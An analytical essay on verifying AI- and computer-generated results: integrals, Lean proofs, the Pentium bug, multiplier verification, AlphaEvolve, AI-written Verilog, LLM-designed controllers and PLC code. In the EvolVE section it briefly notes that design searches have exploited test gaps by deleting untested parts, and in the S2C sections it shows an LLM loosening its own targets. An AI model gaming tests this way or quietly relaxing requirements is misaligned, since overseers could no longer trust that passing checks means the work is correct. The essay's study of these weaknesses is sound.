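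Computing the same integral in a second way can also help catch errors. Jaffe's *Oscillators, Integrals, and Bugs* describes integrals of polynomials multiplied by a bell curve that should equal zero, but for which Mathematica 10.0.1 gave nonzero values. When Jaffe forced it to integrate each term separately and add the results, the answer was right.

### Correct answers that are incomplete

The usual way to check a solution to an equation is to substitute it back in. For instance, squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x² − x − 2 = 0, which has solutions 2 and −1. Substituting −1 into the original equation gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so −1 is a false solution introduced by squaring.

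Substituting solutions back into an equation cannot reveal that one is missing. If a model solves x³ = x by dividing both sides by x, it gets 1 and −1, which both satisfy the equation, but it loses 0. A polynomial equation of degree three has exactly three solutions, counting complex and repeated ones, so counting them would reveal the error. Other kinds of equations may need a separate argument that no solution is missing. If an engineer computes a structure's resonant frequencies and misses the lowest, the design may be dangerous even though every frequency listed is correct.

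*Grading the Graders* (2026) separates checks of correctness from checks of completeness, and also tests whether checking helps. An agent split each problem into parts, solved them, checked them with SymPy and combined the results. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same sort of model working alone solved all 20 every time. The checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, and the agent failed mainly because of how the model split up the problems. An agent with a sound checker can therefore do worse than a model working alone. These problems were too easy for checking to raise the score, so the experiment provides little evidence about hard ones. In one episode, the checker caught a wrong discriminant, 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4, and the model corrected it.

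### Generating integrals and verifying them

Integration suits this kind of checking better than most tasks, because finding an antiderivative can take ingenuity while differentiating one is routine. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), language models normally write out the steps of an integral without any check that they are correct. *Generate, Verify, Refine*, by Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues (2026), describes a method that includes a check. A language model proposes an answer, and an algebra system differentiates it and subtracts the original integrand. If the system can't decide whether the difference is zero, the program compares high-precision numbers instead. If the answer fails the check, the model tries again with feedback. If that fails too, the model proposes a transformation such as a substitution, the algebra system checks it,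 and the model attempts the new integral.

One wrong answer they show is ¼x⁴·sin(x⁴) for the integral of x⁷·cos(x⁴). Its derivative contains an extra x³·sin(x⁴), and adding ¼cos(x⁴) to the answer cancels that term. Another is (1/3)·ln 2 − 5/9 for the integral of x²·ln(1 + x) from 0 to 1. This is about −0.32, although the integrand is never negative on that interval. The correct value is (2/3)·ln 2 − 5/18, about 0.18.

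Their abstract in *SCML-2026*, edited by Buchberger, Charton and colleagues (2026), gives approximate failure rates on 400 difficult integrals:

| Model | First answer | After feedback | After transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60% | 50% | 46% |

The figures are accurate to about one percentage point, or four integrals, so the halving of Gemini 3's failures could be mostly rounding. The larger gains in score are real, but some may come from having a second attempt. Giving the model a second attempt without telling it that the first was wrong would help to separate this effect from that of the feedback. Transformations made a visible difference only for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

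Feedback had failed in one case, the integral of 1/(√x·(1 + √(x(2 − x)))^(3/2)) from 0 to 2. The model proposed the substitution x = 2 sin²θ, which turns 1 + √(x(2 − x)) into (sin θ + cos θ)², so the power 3/2 becomes a cube. On its next attempt, the model found the correct value, √2.

In later slides covering about 1,500 integrals and newer models, Belyy and colleagues report that both steps still add some solutions. The extra attempts raise the estimated cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro from about $16 per 100 integrals for direct answers to $53 for the full procedure.

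Checks can also come before there is a final answer. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think worked on a difficult integral by exploring a tree of possible derivations. At each step the model wrote an intermediate formula and a Python function to evaluate it, and the search program compared the value with a high-precision numerical result. This eliminated over 80% of about 600 branches before the model extended them. The model also wrote the Python, so a matching value is good evidence for the formula only if the function computes that formula.

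### Proofs that Lean can check

Numerical agreement is evidence, but some work needs stronger checks. In the monograph *Uniformization of Embedded Surfaces*, Strickland (2018) follows many claims with the name of a Maple function that rechecks them, and a single file runs every check. He acknowledges that this is not quite as rigorous as using a proof assistant, since the reader still has to trust Maple.

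A proof assistant can remove much of the need for that trust when an answer is easier to check than to find. If Mathematica factorises x⁴ + 4 into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), Lean can multiply the factors out and prove that the result equals x⁴ + 4. The proof does not depend on how Mathematica found the factors. *An Extensible Ad Hoc Interface between Lean and Mathematica* (Lewis, 2017) describes a connection that lets Lean verify certain Mathematica results this way. A fault in Mathematica then cannot make Lean accept a false factorisation, though it can still waste time.

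For other operations, the algebra system has to supply the reasoning as well as the result. Alkahest, an open-source algebra system meant for people and agents, records each rule it applies and can turn some of these records into Lean files. To prove that the derivative of sin(x²) is 2x·cos(x²), the file takes the derivative of sine and the chain rule from Mathlib, Lean's library of proved mathematics. It combines them with the derivative of x², and Lean checks the combination. The example in the documentation has dots in place of one step, so Lean would reject it as printed, but the project's automated tests generate proof files and compile them.

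According to its description, Alkahest 3.8.0 logs every computation but produces Lean proofs for only "a meaningful subset". The source code of the older version 2.0.3 limits the Lean exporter to simple arithmetic simplifications and to rules for trigonometric functions, logarithms, exponentials and integrals. That version proves each step as a separate statement, so someone still has to check that the steps connect and that the first one starts from the intended problem.

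Lean would not have certified 0 as the integral of 1/(2 + cos x). Mathlib's usual theorem for evaluating an integral from its antiderivative requires a proof that the derivative is correct at every point of the interval, and no such proof exists at π. But users need to know what Lean's definitions mean. In Mathlib, dividing by zero gives 0, so tan(π/2) is 0 and the antiderivative F has a value even at π. A theorem about such expressions can be true in Lean and still mislead an engineer who reads the symbols in the ordinary way.

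Besides the wording of the theorem, the user has to trust Lean's axioms, the small program that checks proofs, and the computer that runs it. A proof that uses Lean's faster mode, in which compiled code does part of the work, also depends on the compiler. Proof checkers can have faults too. The developers of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, keep a public list of past critical faults, some of which allowed a proof of a contradiction. Lean can export a finished proof so that a checker written by other people, in another programming language, can examine it again, and a false proof would then have to pass both checkers.

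## Arithmetic circuits verified by algebra

The computer that runs a proof checker can get arithmetic wrong. Intel's Pentium processor went on sale in 1993 with a fault in its division circuit. The chip calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.333739 instead of 1.333820. It did not signal an error, but multiplying its unrounded answer by the divisor would have revealed one, because the product is 256 less than 4,195,835.

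Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed wrong results in October 1994 while computing with the reciprocals of prime numbers, and told the press. Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After weeks of ridicule, it offered them to everyone, at a cost of $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a microscope study of the faulty circuit.

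### Five wrong entries in a table

The Pentium divided much as people do by hand, but in base 4. At each step it used the first few bits of the divisor and the current remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient in a table of 2,048 cells. The digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If a digit was slightly too high, the chip could correct it with a negative digit at the next step.

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) derives the limit of this correction. If every remaining digit is 2, they contribute 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which is 8/3, so the remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor. Five cells close to that limit should have held 2 but held 0. When the chip used one of them, it subtracted nothing and multiplied the remainder by 4 for the next step. The remainder was then about ten times the divisor, and no later digits could make up the difference.

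Intel blamed a script that had dropped entries while copying the table. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this. The chip lacks 16 entries, 11 of them harmless, and the gaps follow a boundary computed from the wrong formula. Cells beyond that boundary held 0 because the division was never supposed to reach them. In the corrected chip, Intel filled all the unused cells with 2, which also made the table more regular and reduced its circuitry from 112 rows to 74.

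Only about one in 9 billion random divisions goes wrong, so a test of a billion random divisions has roughly a 10% chance of finding the fault. The chip reaches the five bad cells, out of 2,048, much less often than it would if it used every cell equally. Edelman shows that it can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below, and that the divisor must have six consecutive 1s at particular binary places.

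Tests written by hand were no more likely to help because, as Pratt (2005) points out in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, nobody writes a test for a table entry they believe to be unreachable. He also found that the error rate depends heavily on the data. When he took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Edelman describes a test program by William Kahan that concentrates on inputs near the table's boundaries, where such faults are likely. It finds faults faster than random testing but, like any test of only some inputs, can't prove that there are none.

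### Gates written as polynomials

A multiplier for two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to try. Computer algebra can check the circuit for all of them in one calculation. Each wire in the circuit carries 0 or 1, and each logic gate is written as a polynomial that gives its output for those values.

| Gate | Output is 1 when | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a | a is 0 | 1 − a |
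| a AND b | both inputs are 1 | ab |
| a OR b | at least one input is 1 | a + b − ab |
| a XOR b | exactly one input is 1 | a + b − 2ab |

The simplest arithmetic circuit is the half adder, which adds two bits. An XOR gate produces the sum bit s and an AND gate produces the carry bit c, which is worth 2. The specification is that 2c + s equals a + b, or

2c + s − a − b = 0

To verify the circuit, the software replaces c and s by the polynomials of the gates that produce them:

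2ab + (a + b − 2ab) − a − b = 0

Everything cancels, so the half adder is correct for every input. Now suppose that someone has used an OR gate for the carry by mistake. The substitution gives

2(a + b − ab) + (a + b − 2ab) − a − b = 2(a + b − 2ab)

This remainder is twice the XOR of the inputs, so the circuit fails when exactly one input is 1. For a = 1 and b = 0, both outputs are 1, so the circuit outputs 3 for 1 + 0.

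Larger circuits are checked the same way. The software starts with the specification of the outputs and substitutes backwards, gate by gate, until only the circuit's inputs are left. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, it can replace a² by a wherever a square appears. After that, a nonzero remainder always means a real error. To find an input that exposes the error, the software can pick a term of the remainder with the fewest variables, set those variables to 1 and set all the others to 0. Every other term vanishes, so the remainder is nonzero for that input. No such complete test exists for formulas with sines and absolute values.

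### Keeping the polynomials small

The method is complete in theory, but the polynomials can become too large to store. The XOR of three bits is

a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc

which has seven terms. Each further bit roughly doubles the number, and the XOR of 20 bits has 1,048,575 terms. Multipliers contain long chains of XOR gates, because they add up many columns of bits. In a correct multiplier nearly all of these terms cancel in the end, but the computer may run out of memory before it reaches the gates whose terms would cancel them.

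Recognising the adders inside the circuit avoids much of this growth. A full adder adds three bits, a, b and c, and its carry is ab + ac + bc − 2abc. The sum bit plus twice the carry equals a + b + c. If the software finds a full adder among the gates, it can make this replacement without writing out the long polynomials. The carry and sum of a half adder are never both 1, so their product is always 0, and the software can delete any term that contains both before it expands into many others.

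*Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) combines such methods in one program. It first looks for adders, then tries a substitution. If the polynomial grows too much, it undoes the substitution and moves on to another gate. It can also replace a wire's variable u by 1 − u when that shortens the polynomial. No single combination of settings works for every multiplier, so Arisca runs several combinations at once and takes the first answer.

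Arisca was compared with three other programs on 310 designs for 64-bit multipliers. The comparison was repeated after two standard optimisation procedures, resyn3 and dc2, had rearranged the gates to make the circuits more efficient.

| Program | Original circuits | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPOO | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA | 245 | 216 | 170 |
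| AMulet | 243 | 23 | 7 |

Arisca solved all 310 original multipliers, but these were the easier circuits. Real chips go through optimisation, and after dc2 optimisation Arisca reached no verdict on 88 multipliers within its limits of 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes. It solved no more of the dc2-optimised circuits than DynPOO did. Li and colleagues also presented Arisca's seven combinations of settings using the same 310 circuits that those combinations solved, and they added more combinations for the optimised circuits. A new kind of multiplier might need another combination.

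Two of the other programs, RevSCA and AMulet, also had faults. RevSCA reported some correct multipliers as wrong because its search for adders did not always preserve the circuit's logic. AMulet sometimes replaced the last stage of a multiplier incorrectly. A false alarm mostly wastes an engineer's time, but a program that alters a circuit before checking it could also approve an altered version that differs from the circuit to be built.

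### Equivalence checking

When engineers change a circuit that already works, the old version can serve as the specification. Equivalence checking connects both versions to the same inputs and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ. A logic solver then looks for an input that makes any of these gates give 1. For the half adder with the wrong carry gate, it might return a = 1 and b = 0. If no such input exists, the two versions always agree.

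Many solvers can write out a proof that no such input exists. The solver first translates the circuits into clauses, each a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The clauses "x or y" and "not x, or y" together imply y. If another clause is "not y", the clauses contradict each other and no input can satisfy them all. Real proofs chain together millions of such steps, which a small, separate program can check. Some algebraic programs, including AMulet, can similarly record their polynomial steps for a checker. Neither kind of proof would reveal that the software had translated the wrong circuit.

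Logic solvers work well on control circuits, but Li and colleagues say that their running time often grows exponentially on heavily optimised arithmetic. An older method, the binary decision diagram, turns each circuit into a standard diagram, so circuits that compute the same function have the same diagram. Bryant used it to check the kind of division table that failed in the Pentium, but for multipliers the diagrams tend to use up the computer's memory. Equivalence checking is easiest after a small change, when most of the gates in the two versions still correspond.

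### AlphaEvolve and Google's AI chips

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each result, and the models then build on the best versions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced that the system had proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's chip for AI. The change, written in the circuit-description language Verilog, "removed unnecessary bits" from a circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. Google integrated the change into an upcoming TPU.

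A bit is unnecessary if it can never affect the result, which can be hard to establish. Suppose a circuit multiplies 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. No product exceeds 255 × 255 = 65,025, so the total is at most 4,161,600, which fits in 22 bits. If the circuit has 24 bits for the total, the top two are always 0 and can be removed. Removing a third bit would give wrong answers for totals of 2,097,152 or more. Random inputs produce totals that average about half that, and they reach it in fewer than one in a hundred trillion tests. A test with every input at 255 would fail immediately, and an equivalence check would find a failing input without the user having to guess which inputs to try.

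The third bit would be unnecessary if the chip's software never supplied such large numbers. But the proof would then depend on an assumption about the software, much as the Pentium's table depended on the belief that certain cells could never be reached.

The announcement says that the change had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked. Google's engineers probably ran an equivalence check, since that is the usual way to check such a change, but the announcement does not name the methods. It also omits both versions of the circuit, the number of bits removed, and the area or power saved, so outsiders cannot repeat the check from it.

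A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. Chief scientist Jeff Dean said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. This may or may not be the circuit from 2025, and the 2026 announcement adds no details about verification.

A mathematical result from the same system is easier to check. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) is about the exponent ω, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for an upper bound on ω. The search used rounded numbers, so the researchers converted its solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything in a separate verification step, rounding each logarithm in the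 direction that could not invalidate the bound. They are preparing to release the solution and the verification code so that others can repeat the check.

### Faster encryption, checked by tests

AlphaEvolve has also optimized software for TPUs, where checking was weaker. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used it to speed up programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Within 24 hours it cut the time for a central operation in one encryption scheme from 10 to 4 milliseconds. Two operations in a second scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

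For the first scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code and compared the decrypted results with the right answers. For the second, it used a hidden test set of fixed inputs and expected outputs. Hiding the answers makes it harder for a program to pass by copying them, but it doesn't make the tests cover more cases. A person reviewed the best program before merging it. Automatically confirming that the old and new programs are equivalent would reduce the need for this review, but Gorantala and colleagues call it an unsolved research problem.

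The largest single gain came when AlphaEvolve deleted a step that converted some numbers to 8-bit integers. This is correct for this program because the encryption method keeps those numbers between 0 and 255, and their existing 16-bit format can hold every whole number up to 256 exactly. It would round 257 to 256. If someone later changed the encryption settings to allow larger numbers, the program could produce wrong results without warning, and tests with the old settings would not reveal the error.

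### What AI-written hardware has to pass

Some recent work on AI-written circuits uses proof. In *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents add support for another number format, TF32, to a working circuit of the type found in TPUs. The circuit multiplies 32 pairs of numbers and adds the products. The specification was a C program that computes the right outputs, together with rules for which inputs are allowed and when to compare the results. People reviewed and approved the specification before the agents started.

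After each attempt, a verification program either confirmed that the circuit matched the specification bit for bit or returned an input on which they differed, which the agent used to find its mistake. GPT-5.4 succeeded after 2 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 after 4. The other models tested all failed within the limit of 20 attempts. The ranking means little because it comes from a single design task. The failures did no harm, because a wrong circuit could not pass the check.

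A wrong circuit could still pass verification if the specification is wrong. For example, if the specification's rules excluded inputs the finished chip will receive, the proof would be valid but the circuit might fail on those inputs. Zhao and colleagues test for such rules and leave the final judgement to a person, who took about a day for this task.

*EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses tests to check the Verilog its system writes and revises. The score is the share of test cases a circuit passes in simulation. The system reached 98.1% on VerilogEval v2, a standard set of circuit-writing problems, and 92% on RTLLM v2, another set. A pass means no test found an error. The reference designs can also be wrong, and Hsin and colleagues prepared a corrected version of VerilogEval v2 after finding inconsistencies in it.

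The same system also makes circuits smaller and faster. On one set of problems, it reduced the product of power, delay and area by an average of 17% compared with contest participants' designs. In this search, smaller circuits scored better if they passed every test, so deleting a part that no test exercises would improve the score. Other design searches have exploited similar gaps. If the Pentium's divider had been scored this way with a test suite, deleting those five table entries would probably have improved its score.

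### A short specification

Multiplication suits proof unusually well because everyone agrees on the right answer. To have Arisca check a circuit that multiplies a 63-bit number by a 65-bit number and adds a 128-bit number, the user types "[63]*[65]+[128]". A reviewer can read that line in a moment and is unlikely to misunderstand it. The check takes 2.44 seconds.

The advantage shrinks even within arithmetic, because number formats with a decimal or binary point need rules for rounding, overflow and special values. In the TF32 task, the specification for the multiplying part grew from 215 lines to 319, while the circuit had 336. Reviewing that specification therefore takes almost as much reading as reviewing the circuit.

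### Timing, power and damaged chips

The polynomials and clauses treat each gate as responding instantly. In a chip, signals take time to pass through the gates, and the result must be ready before the next clock tick. Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of organising the agents' work, and both produced circuits that passed the equivalence check. The estimated delay along the slowest path was 2,069 picoseconds in one circuit and 2,155 in the other. With a clock that ticks every 2,100 picoseconds, the second would be too slow, although its logic is correct. Engineers check delays separately by timing analysis. Equivalent circuits can also differ in how much power they draw and how hot they run.

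Before the Pentium, some of Intel's early 386 processors had an electrical fault of this kind. They made mistakes in 32-bit multiplication, but only at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. The multiplier's logic was correct, so algebraic verification would not have caught the fault, which arose because the chip's layout left too little electrical margin for the worst case. Intel sold the affected chips with the label "16 BIT S/W ONLY".

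A chip made from a correct design can still have a broken wire or a defective transistor. A proof about the design applies only to chips built as designed, so manufacturers test each finished chip with inputs chosen to expose such defects.

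## Controllers designed from a written requirement

A controller reads sensors and adjusts a machine to keep it in a desired state, as cruise control does with a car's speed. To design one, an engineer needs equations for the machine, which control engineers call the plant, and a specification of what counts as good control. Engineers often know less about the plant than chip designers know about transistors, which behave much as their models predict.

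*From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes S2C, a system that takes the plant's equations and a request in plain English and produces a controller as Python code. S2C divides the work among five agents. The first turns the request into numerical targets, and the second sets up an optimisation problem and uses a solver to find the controller. The third tests the controller. If the controller misses a target, the fourth revises the targets and the cycle repeats, up to ten times. The fifth writes the code.

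Li and colleagues follow one design in detail, a controller for NN1, a standard test problem in which the plant is unstable without control. The user asked for an overshoot below 10% as a high priority, a settling time of 16 seconds with a tolerance of 2 seconds, an H-infinity norm below 20 and a decay rate above 0.25. Overshoot is how far the plant swings past its resting point, and settling time is how long a deviation takes to fall to 2% of its peak. The request already contained the numbers, so the first agent, running on GPT-5, had little to do except copy them into a structured list.

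### Limiting the effect of disturbances

The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which a controlled plant can amplify a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, over disturbances of every frequency. H-infinity control means choosing the controller to keep this factor small. For example, take a plant with a single state x, a control input u and a disturbance w:

x′ = x + u + w

Without control, any deviation grows. The controller u = −3x changes the equation to x′ = −2x + w. A steady disturbance of 1 then pushes x to 0.5, where x′ = 0. Disturbances that vary faster move x less, so the H-infinity norm is 0.5.

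Real plants have several states, so x becomes a list of numbers, and the controller u = Kx uses a table of gains K. Engineers can find K with a linear matrix inequality. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x, and negative definite if xᵀMx is negative for every such x. A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix containing unknowns to be positive or negative definite. The unknowns appear in the matrix's entries only to the first power and are never multiplied together. For example, the matrix with rows (−p, 1) and (1, −q) is negative definite exactly when p is positive and p·q exceeds 1, so linear entries can express a curved condition. The average of any two solutions is also a solution, so a solver can't get stuck at a point that is better than the points near it but not the best overall.

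For the plant with one state, S2C's inequality requires P to be positive and this matrix to be negative definite:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2(P + Y) | 1 | P |
| 1 | −γ | 0 |
| P | 0 | −γ |

If the condition holds, the H-infinity norm is below γ. Y replaces the product K·P so that the unknowns K and P are not multiplied together. The solver finds P and Y, and dividing Y by P gives K. Here the condition reduces to 2(P + Y) + (1 + P²)/γ < 0. With P = 1, Y = −3 and γ = 0.51, the left side is about −0.08, which certifies that the controller u = −3x keeps the norm below 0.51. With the same P and Y but γ = 0.49, the left side is about +0.08, and the inequality fails.

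S2C adds a second inequality for speed, which requires every deviation to eventually shrink at least as fast as e^(−αt). Here α is 3.9 divided by the settling time, so e^(−αt) falls to about 2% by the settling time. For NN1's settling time of 16 seconds, α is 0.244. Neither inequality limits the overshoot.

### Six rounds on NN1

S2C tests each controller by simulating it from 50 random starting states for 20 seconds. It also recomputes the H-infinity norm and the decay rate directly from the equations.

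| Round | Overshoot | Settling time | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | under 10% | 16 s | over 0.25 |
| 1 | 93.9% | 18.6 s | 0.21 |
| 2 | 84.2% | 18.2 s | 0.16 |
| 3 | 72.1% | 17.4 s | 0.17 |
| 4 | 58.3% | 16.8 s | 0.28 |
| 5 | 43.5% | 16.3 s | 0.33 |
| 6 | 34.2% | 15.9 s | 0.31 |

The final controller met every target except overshoot, which the user had marked as a high priority. GPT-5 correctly explained that it missed this target because the inequalities do not limit overshoot, and recommended either accepting the design or changing the method. This is a good response, and much better than claiming success.

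The early decay rates don't fit the description of the method. Any controller that satisfies the second inequality with α = 0.244 must have a decay rate above 0.244, but the first three controllers did not. Either the program failed to impose the inequality in those rounds or the published figures are wrong.

S2C also certified only that the final norm was below 18, while direct calculation gave 5.6. The certificate is valid but loose because S2C had raised the lowest γ that the solver could target. Li and colleagues call this limit a floor, and use it to stop the solver from improving disturbance rejection at the expense of everything else.

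### Fourteen test problems

Li and colleagues tested S2C on 14 problems from a standard library, including models of aircraft, helicopters and a reactor. They compared it with solving the inequalities once, without revision, and with two older methods, LQR and PID. LQR minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort. PID, the most common industrial controller, reacts to an error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

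| Method | Stable controller found | Enforced targets met within six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| S2C | 100% | 100% |
| S2C without the floor | 86% | 93% |
| Both inequalities, solved once | 71% | 71% |
| LQR | 64% | 57% |
| First inequality, solved once | 57% | 50% |
| PID | 50% | 36% |

S2C measures overshoot but does not enforce it, so a controller can count toward the 100% in the last column even if it overshoots more than the user asked for. The second row is impossible as it stands, because a controller must be stable to meet the targets.

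The baselines are suspiciously weak. Li and colleagues list 12 of the 14 plants as stable without control, so a controller that did nothing would score 86% in the first column. Standard theory guarantees that LQR finds a stable controller for every plant that is already stable, yet it succeeded on only 9 of the 14. Some of S2C's advantage therefore probably comes from numerical or programming problems in the baselines.

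Li and colleagues also replaced GPT-5 with weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B still found stable controllers for more than 80% of the problems. S2C falls back on fixed rules when a model's revision is unusable, which happened 35% of the time with Llama 4 Maverick. A run with only the fixed rules would have shown how much the language models contribute.

All 14 plants are small, with two to four states each. S2C assumes that the controller can measure every state, that its motors have unlimited strength and that the plant's equations are exact.

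### A certificate for the wrong pendulum

The matrix P in S2C's inequalities serves as a certificate for the controller. A simpler certificate proves only that a system is stable. Take a pendulum hanging in thick oil, with angle x₁ and speed x₂:

x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −2x₁ − 3x₂

The system's matrix A has rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3). The −2 comes from gravity, which pulls the pendulum back, and the −3 comes from friction. The certificate is the matrix P with rows (5/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4), and checking it takes two steps.

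P must be positive definite. It is, because its top-left entry and its determinant, 5/16 − 1/16 = 1/4, are both positive.

AᵀP + PA must be negative definite. The product PA has rows (−1/2, 1/2) and (−1/2, −1/2). Adding its transpose, AᵀP, gives −I, which is negative definite.

To see why this proves stability, let V = xᵀPx = x₁² + (x₁ + x₂)²/4. Like an energy, V is positive unless the pendulum is at rest at the bottom. Its rate of change is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x = −(x₁² + x₂²), so V falls until the pendulum comes to rest, wherever it started. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function.

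Now suppose the real pendulum stands upright on its pivot. Gravity pushes it away from the vertical, so the real equation has +2 where the model has −2. The certificate still passes both checks, because they use only P and the model's matrix A. But the real pendulum falls over. Its tilt grows at a rate of (−3 + √17)/2, about 0.56 per second, so a tilt of 0.1 degrees exceeds 20 degrees within ten seconds. Letting go of the real pendulum would reveal the mistake, but checking the certificate again, even in Lean, would not.

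A certificate can allow for some uncertainty about the plant. The same P works for any value of the gravity term between −11.6 and −0.35, and checking the two ends is enough because AᵀP + PA depends linearly on that term. The certificate would still hold if an engineer had the strength of gravity wrong by half. The range does not cover a gravity term with the wrong sign, and an engineer who is sure that the pendulum hangs down has no reason to include that case.

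### What "fast" means

A correct model doesn't help if the targets are wrong. When a request gives no numbers, S2C instructs its first agent to interpret "fast" as a settling time of 2–3 seconds, "smooth" as an overshoot of 5–10% and "strongly reject" as an H-infinity norm of 1.5–2.0. Two seconds would be far too slow for the reading arm of a disk drive and impossibly fast for a building's heating. The norm also depends on the units used in the equations, so a limit of 1.5 can let a disturbance of one newton move a machine by 1.5 metres or by 1.5 millimetres. As with the steel bar's forgotten weight, none of the later tools can catch a wrong target.

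S2C can also change the targets later. In the fourth round for NN1, GPT-5 relaxed the settling-time target from 16 to 17 seconds, and from the eighth round the instructions allow targets to change by 20–40%. Engineers often negotiate requirements too, but they ask the customer. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 14 designs met S2C's initial targets.

### Control code and model checkers

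Many industrial machines are specified by rules about what may happen and when, rather than by equations. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run such machines. They repeat a short cycle in which they read the sensors, run a program and set the motors and valves.

Engineers can verify PLC programs with a model checker, software that tests whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formal requirement. A requirement, or property, might be that the lift never moves while the gripper is open. A completed check covers every state the model can reach. If the property fails, the checker typically returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it. The main obstacle is the number of states, since a program with 40 on/off values can have over a trillion states. *PLCverif* (2022) describes a tool of the same name developed by CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which uses PLCs in its safety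 systems. The tool automatically translates PLC programs into models and simplifies the models.

LLM4PLC, a system from 2024, used a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker to raise the success rate of PLC code generated by language models from 47% to 72%, as cited in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026). Several other systems followed, but their developers mostly did not measure whether a machine would complete its task.

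In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested generated programs by connecting them to simulated machines. This matters because a program can give commands in the right order and still fail. In one common mistake, the program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift leaves the workpiece behind. They set 100 tasks, with 473 cases that vary timing, starting position and other conditions. They adapted four systems to use GPT-5.5 and compared them with GPT-5.5 writing each program in one attempt.

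| System | Checks while writing the program | Cases in which the machine completed its task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | None | 61.1% |
| LLM4PLC | Compiler, and model checker on a model of the plan | 57.9% |
| Agents4PLC | Compiler, and model checker on a model of the code | 52.9% |
| AutoPLC | Compiler | 63.0% |
| SemaPLC | Compiler and test runs | 55.4% |

The differences from GPT-5.5 on its own could all be due to chance. But GPT-5.5 averaged 62.7% over three runs, and compared with that average, Agents4PLC and SemaPLC do seem to perform worse. The original systems might do better than these adaptations, which had limited budgets. Nobody has compared the simulated machines with physical ones.

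The earlier gain may have disappeared because language models improved. A compiler helps most when a model makes many elementary mistakes, and GPT-5.5 makes few. In a separate measurement on 18 tasks, LLM4PLC revised its first program only five times. Compiling is also weak evidence that a program will control the machine correctly. For the AutoPLC programs that compiled, 40% of cases ended in an incomplete task, a broken safety rule or both.

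The model checkers rarely finished. LLM4PLC's model checker accepted one plan out of 100, ran out of time on 63 and crashed or otherwise failed on 23. When Kim and colleagues gave each of those 63 plans five minutes, 61 still ran out of time. Agents4PLC's model checker verified programs for only 11 tasks. Those programs worked in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rules, while the programs on which the checker ran out of time worked in 148 of 354 cases. The 11 tasks were probably easier, which may explain some of the difference.

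### Who checks the properties

All three failures among the verified programs came from one program. It was supposed to release a workpiece onto a receiver, where a sensor called X22 confirms that the workpiece has arrived. GPT-5.5 treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, so the program it wrote waits for X22 before opening the gripper. The workpiece can't arrive until the gripper opens, so the machine waited forever.

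Agents4PLC had also used GPT-5.5 to write the formal properties, which contained the same misreading. One required X22 to be on whenever the gripper opened, and the program satisfied this property. The model checker had no model of the machine and treated X22 as an input that could come on at any time. It could therefore find sequences in which the gripper opened, although the real sensor would never have produced them.

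At CERN, people who know the equipment examine what the model checker finds. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) reports that this revealed bugs in a safety program before it went into service, as well as deficiencies in its specification. When a program violates a property, either the program or the property may be wrong, and the expert can work out which. If both reflect the same misreading of the requirement, the checker finds no violation for the expert to examine.

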